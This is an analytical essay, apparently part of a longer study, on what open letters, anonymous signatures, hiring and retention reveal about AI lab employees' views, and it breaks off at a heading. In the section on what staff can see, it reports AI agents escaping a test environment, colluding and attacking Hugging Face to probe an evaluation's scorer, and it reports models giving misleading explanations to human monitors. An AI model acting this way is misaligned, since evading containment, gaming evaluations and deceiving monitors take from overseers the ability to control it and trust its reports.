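About nine in ten of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter calling for Sam Altman's return, which made not signing conspicuous. Anyone with the list could work out who the remaining few dozen were, and those employees could guess that they would soon be working for Altman again. Fear usually keeps names off a letter, but here it may have added some. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive and then replaced, signed. So did Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to remove Altman,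 and his signature doesn't show whether he had changed his mind or was trying to keep the company together. An anonymous poll that week could have shown how many of the signers privately agreed with the letter.

### The right to warn, June 2024

Thirteen people signed the second letter. According to The Hill, they were current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and six withheld their names. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Both could be right if one signer had worked at more than one lab.

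They asked AI companies to commit to four principles, which AI for Less Suffering, a small reference site, summarises. Companies should:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns internally;
- accept that staff may take such criticism to regulators and the public;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

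The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because those laws cover illegal activity and many of the risks the signers had in mind were not yet regulated.

The 13 signatures are a poor measure of how many lab employees agreed with the letter. Anyone who had ever worked at a lab could have signed, which is thousands of people, so the share who did rounds to zero. But the signers wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and people who share that fear are unlikely to sign. The letter could have drawn 13 signatures whether the industry had 13 unhappy people or 2,000.

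Former employees also have less to lose than current ones, since no manager can fire them. If staff at a lab agree because dissenters leave, former employees are the people most likely to disagree with the lab. A list of signatories that mixes them with current staff is therefore a poor guide to opinion inside the labs.

Platformer complained that the signers called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. Confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of detail, but so could having nothing specific to report.

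### We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses.

The letter gained signers quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on a Thursday evening. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by March. The organisers said they belonged to no AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that every signer was a current employee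 and let people sign anonymously, which about half had done at the time of Engadget's count.

Alphabet, Google's parent, had nearly 200,000 employees, so 400 signers were about 0.2% of its staff. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000, so its 50 or so signers were at least 0.5%. But most people at Alphabet don't build AI models and may have felt the dispute had little to do with them.

Management's position changed while people were signing. On the Friday, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to a memo that Engadget described. OpenAI employees who signed before then were pressing him without knowing his answer, while those who signed afterwards were agreeing with him, at least on paper. By March the two companies' chief executives were quarrelling in public, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called OpenAI's approach to a deal "safety theater",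 so how far Altman had really adopted the letter's position was in dispute.

Google had reversed its internal ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier, but its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had voiced support for Anthropic's position. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees sent him a separate letter asking Google to set the same limits. Writing to a sympathetic senior colleague is safer than signing a public letter, so some of them may not have signed the public one. Some Google and OpenAI staff later signed a court filing backing Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

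The signers argued that such a list was needed because the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in, which would work only if "none of us know where the others stand". This is close to a description of pluralistic ignorance, but that term means wrongly believing that your colleagues disagree with you, not just being unsure what they think. The signers were also far too few to show that most staff shared their view.

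If employees stay silent because they can't tell how many colleagues agree with them, a running total of signatures can show them, as in Kuran's account of how hidden opposition suddenly surfaces. Anonymous signatures help almost as much as named ones, because they raise the total without exposing anyone. The growth from 200 signatures to nearly 900 is consistent with early signers encouraging later ones, but also with news of the letter simply taking time to spread through a company of 200,000 people.

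### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

The fourth letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the largest and the mildest. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. The letter didn't ask for a slowdown to begin, though CNN's headline described it as a call for one. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said they didn't want a pause now but wanted one to be possible later.

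Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic circulated the letter before its release and shared it with colleagues at Google DeepMind, according to Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*. The letter came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. A copy of the signature list from that day had 1,134 signers, 867 named and 267 anonymous.

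*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes headcounts that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on the same day. The table combines them with the first day's list to compare the number of employees who signed with the number who could have.

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share | Headcount | Signers as a share of headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
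| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | – | – |
| Other companies | 18 | 3 | 17% | – | – |

About 4% of staff at the three main labs had signed. The headcounts are rough because they come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update when they leave. The figure for Google is the least reliable. Some of its signers work outside DeepMind, including a security officer at Google Cloud, so the share of DeepMind staff who signed is below 1.9%. Google's signers make up about 0.1% of all Alphabet staff. The same problem affects the February letter, whose 400 Google signers would be nearly 4% of DeepMind if they had all worked there.

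Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and about five times as likely as DeepMind's. This may reflect a real difference in opinion, since Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. It may also reflect where the letter circulated most. Thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August, only 17% above the first day's figure despite heavy press coverage. Private circulation had apparently already reached most people who were ready to sign.

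Management largely supported the letter. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Both companies endorsed it, though OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", while Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the letter its staff signed (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

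Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that Meta's chief scientist signed the letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called rival labs' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

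### How much a single signature covers

The wording of the July letter helped it to attract so many people. Thezvi, who supported it, praised the organisers for separating preparation from action and for not spelling out the full scale of the dangers, because this let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. That was sensible campaigning, but it makes the result less useful as a measurement. Seventy of the first day's signers left comments, and their reasons for signing were very different:

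- Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that the world was in a deadly race and had to slow down together to survive.
- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do".
- Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think that the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Nate Kratzer of Meta thought that good outcomes were the most likely ones.
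- Danny Sawyer of Google expected any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

Gao and Sawyer both signed the letter, but they agree only that the tools should exist. The letter's text does not support the claim that 1,134 insiders expect a catastrophe.

The letter is least informative about whether employees think the labs are behaving acceptably. The signers attributed the failure to slow down to "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country, and they addressed their request to Washington. An employee who thought her own lab was cutting corners would find nothing in the text that said so, though Swante Scholz of Google said in his own comment that he worried his company was contributing to a dangerous race.

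Jacob Coxon, Amodei and Evan Hubinger are all on the first day's list of signatories. When Coxon and Hubinger signed the same paragraph in July, their dispute over Anthropic's conduct was not publicly visible. It became public less than two months later.

### What an anonymous signature shows

People who sign a letter anonymously, unlike those who sign by name, show that they expect some harm from being seen to hold its view. The 267 anonymous signatures in July mean that at least that many people agreed with the letter but would not say so publicly. Half of the first 450 signers in February were also anonymous, which adds about 225, though some people may have signed both letters.

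Employees may sign anonymously for reasons unrelated to their employer. At Anthropic, 128 people hid their names on a letter that the chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed. They seem to have had little to fear from Anthropic. They may have been worried about strangers online, a future employer or an administration that had opposed international rules for AI. An employee on a work visa has an obvious reason not to appear on a petition to the American government. Others may dislike publicity. Anonymous signatures are evidence of a lab's chilling effect only if the signers were probably worried about how the lab would react.

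Comparing employers gives some support to the idea that management's attitude matters. At Google, which had not endorsed the July letter, 35% of signers were anonymous, twice the share at OpenAI. Google's signers of the February letter were more cautious still. At least about 44% of them were anonymous, even assuming that every OpenAI signer was too. The February letter put them in opposition to the Pentagon and possibly to their own leaders, so they had more reason to be nervous. But the two groups contain different people, and a few hundred self-selected signers are a weak basis for comparison.

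Meta doesn't fit this pattern, because Zuckerberg was the most hostile of the chief executives, yet only 18% of Meta's signers were anonymous. That share is imprecise because Meta had only 62 signers, but the more basic problem is that people will sign anonymously only if they trust the organisers to keep their names secret. Suppose that 100 people at a lab agree with a letter and 40 of them are afraid to sign publicly. If those 40 trust the organisers, the list will have 60 names and 40 anonymous entries. If they don't, it will have only the 60 names, and nobody at the lab will seem afraid. So Meta may have had few frightened supporters of the letter, or many who didn't sign at all.

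Some of the "named" signers are also partly anonymous. A few gave a single name, and one at OpenAI appears as Roon, the pseudonym he uses online. He said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

### What a missing signature doesn't show

On the first day, about 90% of Anthropic's staff had not signed a letter that their chief executive supported. Some presumably disagreed with it. Others agreed but had a deadline that day, or were afraid, or had never heard of it. The list can't tell these people apart. The share of staff who sign depends on three things:

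Share who sign = reach × agreement × readiness

Reach is the share of staff who see the letter in time, agreement is the share of those people who agree with it, and readiness is the share of those in agreement who sign. Very different combinations produce the 9.6% of Anthropic staff who signed. The three combinations below are invented.

| Situation | Reach | Agreement | Readiness | Share who sign |
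|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most staff agree, few act | 80% | 80% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Few staff see the letter | 20% | 60% | 80% | 9.6% |
| Few staff agree | 80% | 15% | 80% | 9.6% |

Private support among those who saw the letter ranges from 15% to 80%. Low readiness to sign is also ambiguous, because it may come from fear or indifference. Organisers could narrow this down by publishing how many people they approached and how many declined, but people who ignore a message give no reason.

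A whole company's absence from a letter can also be hard to interpret. Thezvi remarked that the one lab conspicuously missing from the July letter was xAI, which by then belonged to SpaceX. Its staff may be less worried about AI than people at other labs, or they may worry more about how Elon Musk, who runs the company, would react if they signed. Perhaps nobody sent them the letter, since early reports of its circulation mentioned only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

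### When management supports a letter, and when it doesn't

Joan, the invented employee who thinks her lab cut short its safety tests, could happily and truthfully have signed the July letter alongside the executive who approved the tests. Her dissent would have stayed hidden because the letter gave her no chance to express it. When management supports a letter, the signatures can show how many staff share management's position, but not how many object to something else management does.

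Management's support can also inflate the number of signatures. An employee who is indifferent to international governance loses nothing by signing below his chief executive, and he may hope to be noticed for it. People who disagree with the letter, perhaps because they think AI should move faster, are then the ones with a reason to keep quiet. At such a lab, readers of the letter can't tell dissenters from employees who didn't sign for other reasons, such as being on holiday.

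A letter that management opposes has the reverse bias. Two of the invented labs from earlier each have 1,000 staff and 100 open critics of the employer. The selection lab has no other critics, but the silence lab has 400 more who pretend to agree. If a letter criticising management accepts only real names, it can collect about 100 signatures at either lab, because the 400 are afraid to sign. All the signatures come from people whose opinions a reporter could have learned by asking them.

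Allowing anonymous signatures can reveal the difference. If a quarter of the silence lab's 400 hidden critics trust the organisers enough to sign anonymously, its list grows to 100 names and 100 anonymous entries, while the selection lab's list stays at 100 names. The number of anonymous entries is a minimum for the number of hidden critics. A lab with no anonymous entries may still have hidden critics who don't trust the organisers.

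In 2023, OpenAI's board opposed the staff's letter, but the executives they would be working for if it succeeded had signed it. If staff expected Altman to win, the safe choice was to sign. Whether staff feel free to speak therefore depends on which managers they expect to be in charge afterwards.

The organisers of the 2026 letters could test some of this with records they probably already have. Altman's memo reached OpenAI's staff while the February letter was still open. If the anonymous share among new OpenAI signers fell sharply after the memo and the share among new Google signers did not, fear of OpenAI's management was probably one reason signers had withheld their names. The July letter allows a weaker test, because both endorsements came at or soon after its release, when most people had already signed.

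## Hiring, retention and statements made before joining

A signature on the July letter shows what an employee was willing to say in public once she had the job, but not what she thought before she applied, which is the *h* of the three-number model. Labs don't publish their applicants' opinions, so outsiders have to rely on recruitment pages, data on who moves where, and what staff wrote before they joined.

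### What the labs ask candidates

Every candidate at Anthropic goes through a culture interview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions rather than a full script, which may be why other applicants remembered a milder question about safety reducing revenue.

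A poster on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, wrote that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that "the interviewer didn't seem to like that answer". This is the most direct evidence that disagreement counts against a candidate, but it is one anonymous person's impression. The interviewer also apparently objected to how the candidate ranked money and safety, not to an opinion about AI. A candidate who thinks Anthropic is reckless could truthfully say she would be delighted if it stopped. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense would find the question harder, because it assumes there could be a good safety reason to stop.

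Job candidates can easily guess which interview answers an AI lab prefers. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates spend thousands of dollars on coaching or mock interviews. Interview notes would therefore be a poor record of what staff believed when they joined.

OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the things the company cares about, and also asks for people with "diverse perspectives". It recommends that candidates read the company's 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI (2025) advises applicants to prepare an answer to "Why OpenAI?", but most of its advice concerns working habits such as taking responsibility and explaining one's reasoning.

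Engineers who passed OpenAI's mission test in 2019 and in 2026 may have agreed to different things, because the mission changed in between. In 2024 the company cut its formal mission statement to one sentence that no longer mentions safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). In 2026 Sam Altman published new principles that deal less with a future AGI and more with the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

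Google DeepMind's interview guide puts more weight on competence. Interviewers assess candidates against defined criteria, but an employee who refers a friend must vouch for the friend's "alignment to our mission and values". Candidates sign a non-disclosure agreement before the interviews, which makes accounts like the Blind writer's less likely.

Ruth, Pavel and Joan could all honestly support a mission to build safe AI that benefits everyone. That test is too broad to do much to make staff agree about how fast AI is moving or whether their employer is behaving well. People's decisions about whether to apply may do more. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours told readers that they would fit better at a lab if they had an excellent understanding of the risks of AI. A commenter replied that deciding whether to work at a lab was becoming like deciding whether to work at a leading oil company. Readers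 who accept the advice apply, and those who side with the commenter don't, so the conduct claim would get more support inside the labs than among equally worried people outside, even if interviewers rejected no one.

Labs also screen for temperament. Boris Cherny, the architect of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, looks for people with low egos who are willing to say they are probably wrong, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, describes staff "assuming good intentions even in disagreement". People with these qualities make good colleagues and may be easier to persuade with evidence, but they may also give management the benefit of the doubt. Such screening could raise *p* or *c* without changing *h*.

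### Who stays

Two companies that track careers through public information have published figures on the labs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, used LinkedIn profiles to count how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. Zeki Data, a British firm, followed 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported its results. The first column of the table below comes from SignalFire's data and the other two from Zeki's.

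| Company | Still there after two years | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | – |

Anthropic's 80% retention rate is close to normal for engineers, though it has attracted attention as a sign of loyalty. SignalFire (2026) found that engineers at twelve large technology companies were leaving at about 9% a year, a rate at which 83% would remain after two years. The comparison is rough because the 9% covers engineers of every length of service, while the 80% covers new staff in all roles. Anthropic's figure is also old, covering people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

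These figures limit how much attrition could have increased agreement. If half of an intake agreed with a claim on arrival, and everyone who left in the first two years was a dissenter, agreement would rise only to about 63% at Anthropic and 75% at OpenAI. For agreement to reach 90%, at least 72% of Anthropic's intake or 60% of OpenAI's would have to agree from the start. Attrition could do more over a longer period, but few staff have been at these labs for long. If Anthropic's research staff grew by 152% in the past year, at least 60% of them arrived during that year. At OpenAI's rate of growth the share is about half, so opinion at labs growing this fast depends mostly on recent hires.

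Hires per departure is an unreliable guide to loyalty because it also depends on how fast a company hires. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 a year, their staff are equally likely to leave, but if one hires 200 and the other 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, which could mean more departures, slower hiring or both.

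### Views or pay

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The chief executives of Anthropic and Meta held opposing views on AI's dangers, which suggests that many of those leaving chose their next employer mainly for reasons other than its attitude to risk. Otherwise, DeepMind must have contained two opposing camps that left in similar numbers.

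Three current and two former DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons why staff leave: cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and low morale. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had thought they were joining a research lab and were suddenly asked to build products. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some papers. These complaints are disagreements with the employer, but they have little to do with the danger of AI.

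Staff who turned down larger offers to stay at Anthropic weren't necessarily putting their views before pay. When Meta was making enormous offers in the summer of 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match them and that staff were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. A year later Anthropic was aiming for a stock market listing at $2 trillion, as Fore (2026) reported, so someone who turned down Meta's cash may have come out ahead. Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, a source told Axios.

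Anthropic matches donations that employees make from their shares, up to a quarter of each person's grant. The proportion of staff who donate would show how many put something ahead of wealth, but not what they believe about AI. If most people join for the pay, they should arrive with roughly the same range of opinions as other highly paid engineers, and persuasion, social influence or fear of disagreeing openly would have to explain more of the agreement among staff.

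### Anthropic's split from OpenAI

Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who founded Anthropic in 2021, both came from OpenAI, according to Martin Cid Magazine. The effect on opinion when people who think alike leave one company to start another matters more here than the founders' motives.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and 500 of them think it is too careless. Two hundred of the 500 leave and set up a rival. The share of critics at the old lab falls from 50% to 37.5%, and everyone at the new lab thinks the old one is too careless. Each company is now more uniform than the original, although nobody has changed their mind and half of the 1,000 people still hold the critical view. A reporter who visited only one company would find more agreement than exists across the two.

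Later moves between labs could have continued this process. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Jacob Coxon later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of his views, but SignalFire attributed part of the pattern to Anthropic being a fashionable start-up and DeepMind having a larger, longer-serving team. Sorting by views would also help to explain why Anthropic's staff were more likely than OpenAI's to sign the July letter.

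Sorting between labs can't explain a view common to staff at all of them. If staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all accept the speed claim, then either people who already accept it are more likely to enter the industry, or the agreement arises after people join.

### Responsible people in an irresponsible company

Some writers on AI safety forums argue that a company can behave irresponsibly even if all its employees are responsible people. A company is worth nothing to its owners if it goes bankrupt or helps to destroy the world, so a firm that followed only its financial interests would accept some risk of catastrophe to avoid bankruptcy. Its employees would not want this, but they could fail to prevent it, partly because they are well paid. The firm may also have hired people who doubt the risk or seldom speak up. Employees may expect to be replaced if they refuse to do the work,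 and the few who know most about the danger may rarely talk to other teams. This can happen without any executive planning it, because companies pick up such habits as they grow and competition favours the ones that do.

Staff at the same lab can hold very different views about its dangers and never resolve their differences. An OpenAI employee who joined a discussion of this didn't think a taboo was needed to explain it. The employee said that most people have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading, and that managers find it very hard to give them any. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, and newcomers from Google or Amazon tended to group together and keep their old employer's culture. Hiring only people who agree with the company would also make recruitment much harder.

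But the same employee was sure that selective hiring happens, because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. The employee added that those who do join and later leave mostly go because they feel sidelined. Another commenter replied that this filters out people with strong views on safety. If both are right, OpenAI's staff are selected by their views even if recruiters never ask about them.

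Someone else suggested that staff may knowingly accept a dangerous decision because they believe a worse company would gain power if theirs went bankrupt. The commenter thought this could be sensible at any one company, but was troubled that employees of so many companies believe it of their own. In another comment, someone warned that anyone who fails to find a hidden filter can always propose a subtler one, as can happen in research on sex discrimination in hiring. That is a good reason to prefer experiments such as the Brazilian résumé study to guesses about what recruiters want.

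A lab that hired purely on competence might still not have a representative range of opinion. Skilled people who think the work is wrong would still stay away, and many of those who joined would have no firm opinion. If people without a firm opinion stayed silent in meetings, they could seem to agree, although they would be neither persuaded nor afraid to speak up. The three-number model counts them as dissenters because it has no category for people without an opinion. A survey would need a "no opinion" option to identify them.

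### Departures as a source of influence

When a critic leaves, fewer dissenters remain on staff, but the possibility that others will follow gives the remaining critics some power. Wiblin argued in December 2026 that AI companies give way to pressure partly because they fear losing staff, and discussed a draft federal bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated. The bill would have restricted the states' power over AI companies. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Wiblin urged employees to keep objecting, because the planned changes still wouldn't let states halt dangerous training. Outsiders were also attacking the bill loudly, so it is hard to tell how much the company's fear of losing staff contributed to its decision.

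How much the threat of staff leaving matters depends on who might go. Only a small group of people know how to train the most advanced models, and they often leave together. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two colleagues who had worked with him on the protein-structure system AlphaFold soon followed. A lab that hires 22 people for each one it loses can replace most of its other staff. Even a long run of departures may not change a company's course. DeepMind has kept reorganising around its Gemini models while losing researchers who preferred open-ended science.

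Employees at Anthropic also have some formal power. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing, its founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company. Employees need the founders' support to do this, so it doesn't help them against the founders.

If a company changes its behaviour because it fears resignations, more of its staff may come to approve of it. An anonymous poll would show a rise in approval, which can fairly be counted as persuasion because the company's conduct gave staff a reason to change their minds, even though concern about losing staff had led the company to change first.

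### Comparing signers with what they wrote before

Public records could provide a rough estimate of *h* without any lab's cooperation. Nobody seems to have published such a study, but it could work as follows:

1. Draw 300 names at random from the 867 people who signed the July letter by name on its first day, and find out when each of them joined a lab.
2. Match each signer with a researcher who never joined one but had a similar publication record in the same field at that time.
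3. Collect what both groups published, posted or signed about AI at least a year before the signer joined.
4. Remove names and employers, and have readers who don't know which group a text comes from rate it on the speed claim and the risk claim.
5. Rate what both groups have written recently in the same way.

The last step is needed because the whole field has grown more worried. If signers and their matches started with similar views and only the signers' views changed, something about working at a lab probably contributed. If the signers were more worried from the start, self-selection explains at least part of the difference.

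Missing records are the main problem. Suppose 120 of the 300 signers left a usable statement and 84 of them (70%) were worried about severe risks. Of their 300 matches, only 60 left one, and 24 of those (40%) were worried, a gap of 30 points. But people without strong opinions on these risks seldom write about them. If nobody without a statement was worried, the true shares are 28% and 8%, and the gap shrinks to 20 points. If everyone without a statement was worried, both shares are 88% and the gap disappears.

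The gaps in the record won't be random, either. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no experience of machine learning before they joined, so many of them would have no earlier papers on AI and no obvious academic to compare them with. Young staff have had less time to publish. Some people may have deleted old posts critical of labs before applying, and others may have written posts partly to impress a lab. Both would make staff seem to agree more on arrival than they did, so the study would overestimate self-selection.

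Starting from the signers also leaves out colleagues who refused to sign and people who have already left. Researchers could instead follow everyone named on the papers that the labs published in, say, 2022, including those who now work elsewhere. That would include some of the people who left, but only those senior or lucky enough to be named on a paper.

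## Staff who changed their minds inside a lab

Comparing what staff wrote before and after joining a lab could show that their views changed, but not why. If evidence inside the lab persuaded them, they must have seen something that outsiders couldn't, and some of them should be able to say what it was.

### What staff can see and outsiders can't

Lab staff can use new models before the public can. Those whose jobs require it can also read internal test results and incident logs. An Anthropic employee who anonymously signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that politicians and other outsiders often still suspect that claims about AI's abilities are marketing. The employee wrote that people inside the companies debate whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or in four.

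How long such information stays private varies, even within a single case. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It told the public about a day later. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), which reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

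Outsiders learned who was responsible within about a day of OpenAI finding out, but had to wait another five weeks for a detailed account, which also changed the explanation. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, OpenAI had first said that its models broke in to cheat on an evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

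Staff at the other labs were outsiders in this case. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the break-in an undeniable warning sign when he signed the July letter, but he could have learned of it from the news.

Some evidence reaches the public only as a description. In November 2026, sources told Axios that certain internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Readers know that the tests alarmed the people who described them, but unlike the invented engineer Pavel, they can't rerun the tests.

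### Accounts that name a cause

Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. In a comment on the July letter, he wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including building infrastructure, optimising code, and designing and analysing experiments. He said this had "significantly increased our rate of progress", and he wasn't sure whether or where it would level off. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for additions and answers. Now he writes no code and gives Claude high-level instructions, and it runs experiments faster than he ever could. He expects this trend to continue, possibly until AI development needs almost no human input.

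Joseph and Cloud both describe things they have seen at work, which is better evidence for persuasion than a statement of concern alone. But neither says that he changed his mind, and someone who had predicted all of this in 2025 could have written the same comments. Programmers outside Anthropic also use Claude to write code, so they could have experiences similar to Cloud's. Outsiders would find it much harder to check what share of Anthropic's pretraining work the models do.

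Three other signers do say that they were wrong:

- Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving "a lot faster than I had thought even a year ago".
- Stephanie Chan of Google, who has worked in AI for ten years, said that progress keeps surprising her every few months, however often she revises her predictions.
- Matthew Rahtz, also of Google, called the recent pace a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI models can do.

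None of the three attributes their change of mind to private information, and they may have been reacting to models that anyone could use. Rahtz comes closest, because his job is testing models, but he mentions the job as a reason he should have been hard to surprise. Other signers do name something they saw inside a lab, but they don't report changing their minds.

People tend to forget that they were wrong, so an employee who remembers it is more credible. But the signers were writing in support of a campaign, and saying "even I was surprised" is persuasive. Kaufmann, Chan and Rahtz also changed their minds only about speed. None of the 70 people who left public comments said they had once dismissed the risk of catastrophe or had changed their opinion of their employer.

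The AI commentator Andrew Curran made the broader claim that attitudes among the people he knew at labs had begun to shift in June, because internal tests showed that models were becoming more persistent and more capable. IBTimes UK, which reported this in November 2026, noted that he was describing personal experience. If he is right about the date, the shift began before the Hugging Face attack and the July letter, so neither can have started it. But people looking back on a dramatic summer may remember a gradual change as having a definite beginning. Only something those acquaintances wrote in May and again in July could show whether their views shifted in June.

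### Joe Carlsmith before and after joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote at length about AI risk both shortly before and shortly after he joined a lab, so readers can compare his views. He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he led a team investigating how much danger advanced AI poses. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (3 November 2025), he announced that he would help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. Four months into the job, he examined the case for slowing AI down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (19 March 2026).

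| Topic | November 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more | Thinks humanity may well need some restraint to survive |
| Slowing down | Wants nobody to build superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely | Thinks a wise civilisation would delay superintelligence by several years |
| Working only on slowing down | Against | Against |
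| Costs of slowing down | Briefly mentions concentrated power | Discusses concentrated power, authoritarian rivals and delayed benefits at length |
| Anthropic | Probably good for the world, but he is less sure than he would like | No verdict |

Carlsmith's views on the danger and on slowing down barely changed. He already accepted the risk claim when he arrived, so he is an example of self-selection. In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and his comment was a link to the March essay.

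The main difference is how much attention Carlsmith gives to the costs of delay. In March he warned campaigners against demanding a formal proof of safety, or near-total consensus, before lifting a pause, because waiting has its own dangers. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, and an average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year. On his simple model, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thought that would be easy for some years, but maybe not for decades.

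Carlsmith's second essay may dwell on the costs of slowing down because it was about whether a slowdown could work, which requires a discussion of costs, while the first was about whether to take a job. He was also responding to a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that people alive today should generally want a delay of a few years at most. A sceptic might still suspect Anthropic's influence, since an AI company benefits when people dwell on those costs.

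His other evidence was also public, so an outsider could follow it without access to Anthropic. He argued that a long pause would be hard to maintain, using an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Something he saw inside may still have affected him, because he had expected to receive confidential information and had agreed that Anthropic would approve anything he wrote about his work there.

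### What people say about a job's effect on their judgement

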